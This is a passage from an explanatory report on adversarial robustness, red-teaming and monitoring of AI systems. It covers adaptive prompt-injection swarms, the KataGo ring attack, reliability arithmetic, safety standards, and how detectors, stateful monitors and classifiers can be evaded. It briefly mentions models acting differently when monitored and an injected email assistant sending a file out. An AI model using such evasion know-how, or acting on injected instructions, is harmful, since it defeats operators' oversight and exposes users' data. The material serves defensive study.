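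Jain and colleagues measured the effect of learning with 21 scenarios in which one language model attacked another. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could read the replies to its earlier attempts, while the defending model started afresh each time. In the first round, attacks succeeded 0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and 1.0% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Over 15 rounds the rates rose to 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, and they were still rising when the rounds ran out. (The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives a range of 8.3% to 19.0%.)

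That rise doesn't prove learning, since 15 independent attempts with a 1% chance of success each would already give a 14% chance of at least one success. A separate experiment on three scenarios provides stronger evidence. Attackers had 15 attempts per contest, and those who could see their past attempts won 13 of 36 contests, while those who couldn't won none of 36. By the formula above, the second group's true rate could be as high as 8%, still far below the first group's 36%.

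A defence that does well in tests against one attacker can fail against a better one. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) built an attacker from 16 agents that share notes and see each other's best results. They tried it on 100 scenarios with different models running the agents. When Gemini 3.6 Flash ran them, the swarm never hijacked Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, within 150 queries per scenario. If those 15,000 failures were independent, they would put the success rate below 0.02% per query, or about 3% per scenario. When Argon ran the agents, the swarm hijacked the target in 13% of scenarios within 150 queries and in 34% within 320.

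These percentages probably overstate the danger to someone using a Gemini product. Kurakin and colleagues had switched off the defences outside the model, and the injected tasks were harmless, such as logging a blood-pressure reading, which made them harder for the model to recognise as attacks. They chose harmless tasks to test whether the model follows a stranger's instructions at all, and point out that an attacker could combine several harmless steps into a harmful one. They also report that fewer than 1% of attacks transferred from the Gray Swan contest succeed against recent Gemini models, a figure that on its own would have led a developer to think the problem was nearly solved.

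### Red teams in military programmes

According to the National Academies, US policy on autonomous weapons, revised in January 2023, requires the Pentagon's director of operational testing to judge whether the weapons that office oversees have met standards for testing in realistic conditions, "including potential adversary action". The National Academies want red teams, which attack their own side's systems as an adversary would, to discover attacks, and regular testers to then check systems against them. Because nobody can try every possible backdoor trigger, they suggest that testers simulate a triggered backdoor and see whether the system's monitoring detects it.

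The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, first tried to improve the tests. Its GARD programme released a public testbed, datasets and tools for attacking proposed defences. Homeland Security News Wire's *Aiding Evaluation of Adversarial AI Defenses* quotes programme manager Bruce Draper, who took cryptography as his model because its methods improved once outsiders could attack them openly.

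DARPA's current programme, SABER, uses red teams to attack whole vehicles. According to DARPA's *SABER*, researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks under well-controlled conditions, so the risks to AI systems on a battlefield "remain largely unknown". SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes a roughly two-year plan. After four months of preparation, the red team spends nine months on four exercises against unmanned ground vehicles, improving its methods after each, and then does the same with drones. It may attack the sensors, the data links and the surroundings as well as the model.

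Two features of SABER's design would be useful elsewhere. The red team receives different amounts of information about the system, which lets DARPA measure how much an adversary gains from inside knowledge. The team must also consider several sensors at once, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). A pattern that fools a vehicle's camera may not affect its laser scanner.

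SABER's results do not appear to be public, and some of the work has only recently begun. In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract for software and field tests. In an earlier trial, held in Australia in late 2023, Australian scientists simulated electronic, optical and navigation attacks on British and American robotic vehicles (Cooper, 2024, *DOD, International Partners Test Robotic Vehicles & Sensors in Joint Trial*). A Pentagon official called this "rigorous red teaming", but the announcement gave no success rates. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether military vehicles are as easy to fool as the language models in published research.

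### What a credible report states

A buyer who reads that a defence "stops 99% of attacks" needs to know several other things before the number means anything.

- The threat model should cover what the attacker sees after each attempt and assume that he knows the defence. Small details matter. In one experiment by Jain and colleagues, attack success fell from 57.4% to 31.5% when the defending model could remember earlier attempts, so a report should say whether an attacker can start a new session each time.
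- The budget covers queries, computing power and the skill of the people or models attacking. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) allows its adaptive attacker up to 10 rounds. A defence that falls within 10 rounds is weak, but one that survives may not be strong. The median successful search against GPT-5 Mini took between 38 and 110 queries, depending on the defence.
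- The number of attempts should come with a confidence interval and a statement of whether the attacker could learn from one attempt to the next.
- The unit of success can change the result completely. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, only 0.2% to 0.3% of submissions beat Prompt Sandwiching on GPT-5 Mini. Counted by scenario, the participants beat it outright. The report should also say who judged success, because automated judges make mistakes. One attacking model learned to earn high scores by repeating a string many times, which is why the team checked its successful attacks by hand.
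- False alarms are harmless inputs that the defence blocks. A filter that wrongly blocks 1% of messages would stop 100 genuine emails a day at a company that receives 10,000.
- Lost usefulness is the drop in ordinary tasks completed. PIGuard resisted the search attack better than the other detectors, but with Gemini 2.5 Pro it cut completed tasks from 74% to 39%. Few operators would accept that for a defence that still failed in 71% of attacked scenarios.

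The report should also name the exact versions of the model and the defence, because an update to either may change the results.

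## Reliability and why it does not imply security

Red teams measure how well a system holds up against an opponent. Most other testing measures its reliability in ordinary use, where reliability is the probability that a system works correctly for a stated time under stated conditions.

The simplest calculation assumes a constant failure rate *λ*, the expected number of failures per hour. The reliability over *t* hours is then

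*R*(*t*) = e^(−*λt*)

If a scanner's X-ray tube fails on average once every 10,000 hours, the chance that it runs for 1,000 hours without failing is e^(−0.1), or about 90%. The same tube might fail sooner in a hot, dusty hall, so a reliability claim has to state the operating conditions.

A model doesn't wear out. It fails when an input arrives that it gets wrong, so its failure rate depends on how often such inputs turn up. Let *D*(*x*) be the share of ordinary inputs that are exactly *x*. The probability of failure per input is

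*p* = Σ_*x* *D*(*x*) · [the model fails on *x*]

where the bracket is 1 if the model fails and 0 if it doesn't. The chance of getting through *n* independent inputs without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A scanner that makes a serious error on one bag in 100,000, and sees 1,000 bags a day, has about a 74% chance of getting through a 30-day month without one.

### What ordinary testing can support

Engineers can't list every possible bag, so they estimate the failure rate from a sample. Suppose they test the scanner on 1,000 bags containing weapons, packed in ways officers have seen, and it misses 20. The estimated miss rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2% to 3.1%. The estimate applies to the checkpoint only if the test bags resemble the bags that will arrive there. That resemblance is doubtful even without an adversary, because officers' records leave out the weapons they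 never found.

An adversary breaks the premise altogether by choosing the inputs. In the formula, he replaces *D* with a distribution *A* of his own:

*p_A* = Σ_*x* *A*(*x*) · [the model fails on *x*]

The model and its errors are the same as before. But an adversary who can find and reproduce one way of packing that always beats the scanner can use it every time, so *p_A* is 1 however small *p* is. A larger sample of ordinary bags would give a more precise estimate of *p*, but it would not measure how hard that packing is to find.

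The adversary also chooses when and where failures happen. If five airports use the same scanner, each independently misses 2% of weapons, and one weapon passes through each airport on the same morning, the chance that all five are missed is 0.02⁵, or about three in a billion. But five smugglers who share a packing method that reliably evades the scanner can cause all five misses on any morning they choose.

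Ordinary tests can still expose poisoning that lowers a model's general performance, as the National Academies point out, but not a backdoor.

### Two detectors that fail together

A common way to make a system more reliable is redundancy, which means adding a second part that does the same job. Suppose each bag goes through two detectors, either of which can raise an alarm, and each misses 2% of threats. If their failures are independent, both miss 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of threats. (The airport pays for this in false alarms. If each detector flags 5% of harmless bags, again independently, the pair flags 9.75%.)

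Without independence, the calculation is

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

Some bags may be too dense for either detector to scan. If such bags account for a tenth of each detector's misses, the pair misses about 0.23% of threats, nearly six times the figure for independent failures. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure.

An attack can also be a common cause of failure. Suppose 90% of attacks beat the first detector, and half of those also beat the second. Both detectors then fail in 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of attacks, more than 1,000 times the 0.04% the operator expected. The second detector is still worth having, because without it 90% of attacks would succeed. But the 45% figure holds only if the adversary built the attack against the first detector alone. An adversary who can test against both detectors can search for an input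 that beats both.

A second detector helps less the more weaknesses it shares with the first. Two networks trained on the same scans tend to rely on the same fragile features. Training them on separate data removes some shared weaknesses, including any that one dishonest contractor put into the labels.

Using two sensors that rely on different physical principles should help more, because the adversary has to beat both with a single object. An X-ray image depends on how materials absorb radiation, while a metal detector responds to how they conduct electricity. Turning a steel knife edge-on may hide its outline from the X-ray scanner, but the metal detector can still respond to the steel. This only works for threats that both sensors can detect, and a ceramic knife gets past the metal detector without any attack. The argument also rests on physics, so an operator would still have to measure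 how often attacks beat both sensors. If both sensors feed the same model or receive updates from the same server, an adversary may be able to defeat both by attacking that model or server.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

The clearest evidence that excellent average performance can hide a severe weakness comes from Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary was another program, restricted to legal moves. It could query KataGo's neural network on any position but couldn't see the weights.

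KataGo learned by playing against itself. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict the replies. The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early. After the researchers added a rule against premature passing, that adversary lost all 1,000 games.

A second adversary, trained against the patched version of KataGo, found a deeper flaw. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. The table shows how often this adversary beat the unpatched KataGo at different numbers of visits, which are the search steps KataGo makes before each move.

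| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 (already superhuman) | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Ten million visits take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, so extra search isn't a practical defence.

The adversary plays Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs, who would have no chance against KataGo. A person can also carry out the attack without computer help. A Go expert on the team learned it from the game records and won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

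People had used KataGo as a playing partner and analysis tool since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the flaw before. All that play was a huge test under representative use, but it didn't reveal the flaw because such rings presumably seldom arise between competent players. Misjudging them therefore barely lowers KataGo's average strength, so it can be highly skilled on average and still play terribly in the worst case.

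### Attempts to repair the Go programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developers set a small share of its training games to start from ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training, the adversary won 47% of games against an updated KataGo at 4,096 visits.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences by training new adversaries against each. The first was the KataGo developers' own training on ring positions. The second was nine rounds of alternating attack and retraining. The third replaced KataGo's type of network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

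| Defence | KataGo-style program's visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four adversaries used some form of the ring attack. Another adversary beat the December 2023 program in 91% of games at 512 visits with an unrelated trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones.

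The defences made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, a newly trained adversary, using less than 5% of the computing power spent on the defended program, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took few resources, but they couldn't stop an adversary that kept training against the repaired program.

Adding a system with a different design for redundancy may protect only against attackers who can't practise on it. The original adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games against the vision transformer at 512 visits. That low rate didn't show that the two designs fail independently, because an adversary trained against the vision transformer beat it 78% of the time. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the shared weakness comes from learning through self-play, as both networks did.

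Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, and versions of KataGo later than May 2024 may do better. But Go should have been easy to defend, because the adversary has few legal moves, the program plays far better than any human, and it trains against an opponent from the start.

### Operating domains, fallbacks and abstention

Safety engineers start by limiting the conditions in which a learned component may operate. For a self-driving car, these conditions, such as road type, speed and weather, make up the operational design domain. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) lists among its references ISO 34503:2023, an international standard for writing one. The domain supplies the "stated conditions" in a reliability claim. If the training data contains no freezing weather, for example, the developers can exclude temperatures below zero and make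 the car check a thermometer.

Such a list describes road and weather conditions, and an adversary can attack without violating any of them. For example, someone could tape a printed pattern to a sign on a dry, sunny day.

A system switches to a fallback mode when it leaves the conditions it was designed for or a part fails. A self-driving car, for example, might hand control to the driver, or slow down and stop. The fallback needs its own sensors or logic, because if it relies on a model that an adversary has fooled, it will repeat the model's error. The fallback can also be a target, since an adversary who wants to block a road only has to trigger it so that cars stop.

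A model can also abstain, passing an input to a person when its confidence is low. Suppose a scanner sends an officer every bag for which its confidence is below 90%, and 3% of bags fall below that level. At 10,000 bags a day, officers have 300 extra bags to open, but they now decide the cases where the scanner's confidence is lowest.

Abstention works only if the model's confidence is low when it is wrong, and under attack its confidence is often high. Goodfellow and colleagues' network had high confidence in its answers for the altered digits it misread. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. The National Academies warned in 2023 that models can't robustly detect inputs unlike their training data, and that even an update to a sensor's software can shift the data a model receives. Separate checks on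 incoming data can help with such drift.

### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a particular use. It breaks a main claim into smaller ones and ties each to evidence and assumptions. For the scanner, the main claim might be that the risk of a missed weapon is acceptably low at one airport. The supporting claims might be that the scanner misses at most 3% of weapons, that an officer checks every uncertain bag, and that the machine stops the belt if its X-ray source fails. For learned components, *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes AMLAS, a method that makes building the assurance case part of developing the model.

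The list of assumptions is the useful part for security. The 3% figure rests on the assumption that test bags resemble real ones, and a reviewer who sees this in writing can ask what happens when a smuggler packs the bag. Answering that requires a separate claim, with its own threat model and evidence from adaptive attacks. If the case relies on two detectors, it also needs evidence of how often one attack beats both.

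### The road-vehicle standard

The main safety document for AI in cars is ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024 (ISO, 2024). It is a publicly available specification, a less established type of document than a full international standard. ISO marked it for revision in a record dated 10 February 2026 and registered the first part of a planned replacement series on 7 October 2026, so the replacement is at a very early stage.

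ISO/PAS 8800 extends two existing standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a failed chip, and ISO 21448 covers functions that work as designed but aren't good enough, such as a camera system that can't recognise a pedestrian in an unusual costume. ISO explains that the technology is too varied and changes too fast for detailed rules about what makes a product safe enough. Manufacturers must therefore build an assurance argument for each project.

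Developers first set safety requirements for the AI system. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), they should derive these from sources that include the vehicle's safety requirements, a definition of the possible inputs, and weaknesses found in operation. Other clauses cover datasets, system design, testing, safety analysis and confidence in software tools. After release, manufacturers collect field data, periodically re-evaluate the argument, and revalidate and reapprove any retrained model.

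At the start of this process, ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that somebody has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves in some conditions and hand back to the driver in others. A developer can't tell from a limit on crashes per hour alone how many pedestrians a camera may miss in one frame.

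The scope of ISO/PAS 8800 covers inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors, but doesn't mention deliberate attack. None of the document's clause headings is about cybersecurity, although *Understanding ISO/PAS 8800 in Vehicle Safety Systems*, from the trade publication Automotive IQ, says the document emphasises it. According to ISO, a related specification for automated driving, ISO/TS 5083, outlines cybersecurity considerations. Manufacturers otherwise have to rely on separate cybersecurity standards.

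### The draft aviation standard

Aviation has no finished equivalent. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for the industry, are drafting one document under two numbers, ARP6983 and ED-324. Their presentation of the seventh draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's page for the working group, *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft and now gives a target of 31 December 2026. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments.

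The first edition will cover only models that learn from labelled examples before deployment and don't change in service. Aviation engineers grade functions by the harm a failure could do, from level A for catastrophic failures down to level E for those with no effect on safety. Developers will be able to use the document only for functions up to level C, which excludes the two most dangerous levels.

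Within those limits, developers must treat the model and the data processing it needs as a single unit. They set requirements for performance, data quality and the development process for the whole system, and must provide more evidence when the possible harm is greater. SAE International and EUROCAE describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". That is a reasonable view of reliability, but an error rate measured on ordinary flights doesn't limit what an adversary can do.

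The draft explicitly excludes information security. In July 2025 the committee approved a subgroup to study this gap, and EUROCAE lists its report on information security concerns as another draft, due on 31 December 2026. Until better guidance exists, an aircraft manufacturer that follows the draft will need a separate threat model and adversarial tests to support any claim about deliberate attack.

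## Monitoring a deployed model

Red-team tests and assurance cases mostly examine a system before release. After release, the operator no longer chooses the model's inputs, and attackers can try things no tester thought of. Monitoring means collecting data about a system in use to find the attacks and failures the tests missed.

An operator can watch six kinds of signal.

| Signal | Attack it could reveal | What it can miss |
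|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Crude evasion, known prompt injections, a flood of decoys | An altered input that looks ordinary |
| Queries over time | A black-box search for an adversarial example | An attack built on a substitute model |
| Internal activity of the model | Jailbreaks, some unusual inputs | Attacks that leave the activity looking normal |
| Outputs | A jailbreak that worked, a leaked secret | A plausible but false answer |
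| Tool calls | An injection that takes over an agent | A false summary that needs no tool |
| Outcomes | Any attack with a visible loss, including poisoning | Losses that nobody notices |

*SoK* (2025), a survey of language-model attacks and defences, sorts detectors by whether they examine inputs, outputs or internal states. The other three signals help when a request looks normal by itself and becomes suspicious only alongside other requests or once somebody sees its effects.

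### A drift test

Drift is a change over time in the data a deployed model receives or in the relationship it has learned between that data and the correct answers. Operators can test for changes in the data without knowing whether the model's answers were right.

Suppose an airport knows how its baggage scanner's scores usually fall into four bands, and compares them with 1,000 of today's bags.

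| Score | Expected bags | Today's bags |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 700 | 650 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 200 | 220 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 70 | 90 |
| Above 0.75 | 30 | 40 |

The chi-squared test squares each difference, divides it by the expected number and adds up the results:

50²/700 + 20²/200 + 20²/70 + 10²/30 ≈ 14.6

If nothing has changed, the total exceeds 11.3 on only 1% of days, so today's bags probably differ from the usual ones. An airport that runs the test daily with this limit will still get three or four false alarms a year.

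The test doesn't show what caused the change. Skiers may have started arriving with heavy boots, the X-ray tube may be failing, or somebody may be sending decoys through. The test also can't detect a lone smuggler who lowers one bag's score from the top band to the bottom, because that changes two of the counts by only one each, far less than the normal daily variation.

For a service with a million requests a day, by contrast, a fall from 70% to 69% in the lowest band would be over 20 standard deviations from normal, yet it might not matter. Operators of large systems therefore need to set a minimum size of change as well as a statistical limit.

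A change in the relation between inputs and their correct labels is harder to detect. If smugglers switch to a blade that looks like a harmless comb on the scan, the distribution of scores may stay the same even though more of the low-scoring items are weapons. Only someone who knows what was in the bags can measure that increase.

### Unusual inputs

Out-of-distribution detection examines inputs one at a time and flags those that don't resemble the training data. A common method measures how far the model's internal values for an input lie from its values for ordinary inputs. If the operator sets the limit so that 99% of ordinary inputs fall inside it, the monitor will flag the other 1%.

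*LingoLoop Attack* (2025) reports a test of this kind of monitor on 50 clean and 50 altered images. The attack alters images to make a model that reads them write endlessly, which wastes computing power. The monitor flagged an image if the average size of the model's internal numbers fell too far below normal.

| Limit | Attacks caught | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The normal average | 88% | 58% |
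| One standard deviation below | 76% | 36% |
| Two standard deviations below | 56% | 12% |

None of these settings would suit a busy service. If clean images followed a bell curve, only about 2% of them would fall more than two standard deviations below the average, so the 12% also shows the risk of setting limits by formula. Counting false alarms on a separate set of ordinary inputs is safer.

An adversarial example may not be unusual in any way that a monitor measures. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) showed that ten detectors could be bypassed, many of them even by an attacker who didn't know which detector was in use. It concluded that the properties researchers had believed were intrinsic to adversarial examples are not.

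### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that a good enough detector of altered images would also provide a robust classifier, though possibly one too slow to use. Many researchers had assumed that detecting an altered image would be easier than classifying it correctly.

In this proof, a detector is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust at distance *ε* on an image *x* if it labels *x* correctly and, for every image within *ε* of *x*, either gives the right label or rejects the image. (The first condition excludes a detector that rejects everything.) Such a detector can be turned into a classifier that is robust at *ε*/2:

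1. Give the detector the image *z*, which an attacker may have altered. If the detector returns a label, use it.
2. If it rejects *z*, search the images within *ε*/2 of *z* for one that the detector accepts, and use the label of that image.

Suppose the attacker made *z* by changing *x* by at most *ε*/2. The search will find an image, because *x* itself is within *ε*/2 of *z* and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is within *ε*/2 of *z*, and therefore within *ε* of *x*. The detector never gives a wrong label that close to *x*, so the classifier's answer is right.

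The search could take impossibly long, so the theorem doesn't provide a practical classifier. Tramèr uses it to check whether claims about detectors are plausible. A detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 implies a classifier with 90% at 4/255, but the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79%. The implied classifier would be slow, but it would still be a breakthrough because robustness seems to be limited more by a lack of data than computing power.

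Tramèr checked 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. One detector had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% at an ℓ2 distance of 2.9, while the best classifier reached only 30% at half that distance. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks, so the claims were probably wrong.

The theorem also holds in reverse, so a classifier robust at *ε*/2 can be turned into a slow detector robust at *ε*. If the RobustBench leader's 73.71% at 8/255 is its true robust accuracy, a detector with at least that accuracy at 16/255 is possible in principle. But it might reject or mislabel up to 26% of unaltered images.

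These results make it implausible that a simple statistical test on single images will stop every small alteration, but they don't prove it impossible. They also don't apply to a monitor that compares many queries, or to printed patches, whose usual measure of size doesn't satisfy the rule that lets the proof add the two distances. An imperfect detector can still be worth having if it makes the attacker spend more time or money.

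### Repeated near-identical queries

An attacker who searches for an adversarial example by querying a model usually sends a long series of nearly identical images. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a monitor that looks for such series. It stores a compact description of each account's recent queries and measures the average distance from each new query to the 50 most similar earlier ones. If the average falls below a threshold, the operator closes the account. The team set the threshold so that random images from the CIFAR-10 training set would cause false alarms 0.1% of the time.

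Two standard attacks still succeeded every time, but the first needed 14,720 queries on average and set off 288 alarms, and the second needed 325,200 and set off 6,377. Both set off about one alarm per 51 queries, the highest rate possible when the monitor needs 50 earlier queries for comparison. An attacker could avoid alarms by sending only 50 queries from each account, but the first attack would then need about 295 accounts, slightly more than the number of alarms it set off. Disguising the queries by rotating the images or changing their brightness didn't help much either. In tests of such disguises on the second attack, the average number of alarms never fell below 100.

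*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) compares queries across all accounts, so opening new ones doesn't help the attacker. It reduces each image to a set of short codes, and two nearly identical images share most of their codes. It detected four of the five attacks tested within two to six queries and the fifth within 40 on average. When it rejected every query it flagged, no attack succeeded.

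*Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) describes later attacks that adjust the size and direction of each change to keep the queries just different enough to avoid detection. Honest users can also send similar images, and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera. It describes an alternative that flags accounts with many queries for which the model's top two answers are almost equally likely, because attackers often work near the boundary between two answers.

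None of these monitors can detect an attack developed without querying the deployed model. An attacker can prepare the input on their own model and send the deployed one only the finished version. Checking for similar queries may also help against model theft. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) notes that some methods of copying a model also rely on highly similar queries.

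### Misuse spread over several accounts

People who misuse AI agents can divide a harmful job into requests that each look innocent. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) cites a campaign against thirty targets. Anthropic uncovered the campaign by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. The paper's monitor gives each conversation a suspicion score and groups similar conversations from different accounts. If a group contains several moderately suspicious conversations, a language model reads them together and judges whether they belong to one campaign.

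In simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, Brown and colleagues' monitor caught 65.8% of harmful campaigns and wrongly refused something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. A monitor that read each conversation separately caught 55% at the same false-alarm rate. With only ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, Brown and colleagues' monitor caught between 81% and 87%, though with more false alarms. Six testers who knew exactly how the monitor worked attacked it for two months, and the researchers used the results to improve it. They concede that an attacker who puts enough effort into disguise can still evade it.

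### Input and output classifiers

An input classifier is a second model that reads a request before the main model answers, and an output classifier reads the answer before the user gets it. Either can stop the exchange. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early version of Anthropic's system, which used both. The system increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

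*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor designed to stop answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its two-stage check reads each answer together with the request, because an answer in coded language may look harmless to a classifier that hasn't read the instructions for the code.

The first stage is a linear probe, which multiplies the main model's internal numbers by learned weights and adds up the results. This adds almost no computation because the model already computes those numbers. In an example using Google's open Gemma models, the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about eight billion. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate language model reads and scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. Google has adopted probes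 too, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

Anthropic ran the new system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe sent 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. This is an upper limit on false refusals, since some of the flagged requests may have been harmful. The older design originally flagged 0.38%, but a retrained version flagged only 0.073%, which is the fairer comparison. The new classifiers cost 3.5% as much to run as that retrained version, and they probably add less than 3.5% to the cost of running the main model.

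Paid testers spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on the new system. They found one serious weakness, an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions, but no attack that got such answers to all eight. The retrained older design had 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, testers would find about 3.7 on average in 198,000 attempts, and would find one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The new system may well be stronger, but this comparison doesn't establish it. Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts outside the paid programme used substantial effort and automated tools to break an intermediate version on every question.

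### When attacks are rare

A monitor can be very accurate and still raise mostly false alarms. If ten of a service's million requests are attacks, a monitor that detects 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests will raise about 1,000 false alarms and detect about ten attacks.

- Real attacks flagged: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- Harmless requests flagged: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

The probability that an alarm is real is therefore

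9.5 / (9.5 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

Out of about 1,000 alarms, nine or ten come from attacks. An analyst who spends five minutes on each alarm would need 84 hours to check them all, and might start to dismiss them without looking after a hundred false ones in a row.

Raising the detection rate to 100% would barely change this, because the false alarms come from the huge number of harmless requests. A second check on the flagged requests helps much more. Suppose this check recognises 90% of the attacks that reach it and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless requests.

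| | Attacks | Harmless requests | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first check | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| After the second check | 8.6 | 10 | 46% |

The analyst's work falls from 84 hours to about an hour and a half, but the two checks together miss 14.5% of attacks, compared with 5% for the first alone. The operator can catch some of these missed attacks by making the first check more sensitive. It will then flag more harmless requests, but those that the second check clears only add computing time. Anthropic's system uses this approach, which is why its probe can flag 5.5% of traffic while the system refuses only 0.05%.

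The calculation assumes that the second check wrongly flags only 1% of the harmless requests that the first has wrongly flagged. If both checks react to the same words, a chemistry teacher's question may trigger both. If that rate were 50%, 500 false alarms would remain. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores agreed less closely with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other, which helps explain why combining a probe with a classifier works well.

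The same arithmetic applies to the monitor that compares accounts. Its false-alarm rate of 1.47% means a wrongful refusal in about 400 of 27,200 harmless conversations. Real services have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, so an operator might use such a monitor to choose cases for review rather than to block users automatically.

### What practitioners say is missing

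In March 2026, NIST published a survey of the field as AI 800-4. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on 87 papers and three workshops, held in April and May 2025, with experts from over ten federal agencies and about 200 from outside government. The document collects problems and opinions and does not set requirements. It divides monitoring into six categories:

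- functionality, or whether the system still works as intended
- operations, or whether its infrastructure provides a consistent service
- human factors, or how people and the system interact
- security against attacks and misuse
- compliance with laws and other rules
- large-scale impacts on people.

The security part is surprisingly thin. Rao and colleagues list only one barrier specific to it, the difficulty of detecting deceptive behaviour, which here means a model acting differently when someone is monitoring it. That problem comes from the model itself rather than from an attacker. They discuss the reporting of incidents and vulnerabilities under the problems common to all six categories. Workshop participants didn't know where to report a model's bad behaviour as opposed to an ordinary security flaw, and each incident database uses its own criteria.

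The logs of one agent's work may be spread across many machines and companies, which makes it hard to collect them and reconstruct what happened. More logging doesn't always help, because logs can contain private data that an operator may not be free to share.

Human factors have the longest list of gaps. Practitioners know too little about how people and AI systems influence each other, and about who users are, what they intend and how they behave. Practitioners also make too little use of the usage data they already collect. These gaps matter for security because a monitor often has to judge intent. For example, a request to list a network's weaknesses could come from its owner or from an intruder.

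NIST's summary, *New Report*, lists how often to monitor and how to balance automated and human checks among the open questions. One workshop participant said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

### From an alarm to recovery

Suppose the airport engineer's email assistant sends the scanner's threshold file to an unknown address, and a monitor on its tool calls raises an alarm a minute later.

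An analyst starts with triage, deciding whether the alarm is real and how far the problem extends. She reads the original email and the log of tool calls, not the assistant's summary. The email contains hidden white text, and the engineer never asked the assistant to send the file anywhere. A search of the mail server shows that 40 other employees received the same message.

Next, the analyst suspends the assistant's ability to search files and send mail for all staff, and replaces any passwords or access keys it could have exposed. She then checks that the old ones no longer work, because a mistake like Cline's would leave one active.

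Staff now need a fallback. They can read their own email for a few days, but the scanner is more urgent because the smuggler knows its thresholds. Until engineers change those thresholds, officers examine the image of every bag and open more bags by hand.

Before anyone deletes the email, the analyst saves a copy as evidence, along with the full prompt, the tool calls, any notes that the assistant saved, and the exact versions and settings of the model and its software. A language model's output is usually partly random, so running the same prompt again may not reproduce the attack. She also records a digital fingerprint of each file so that others can check that nobody has changed it. If the mail server, the file store and the model's supplier keep separate logs, she may need all three to establish the order of events.

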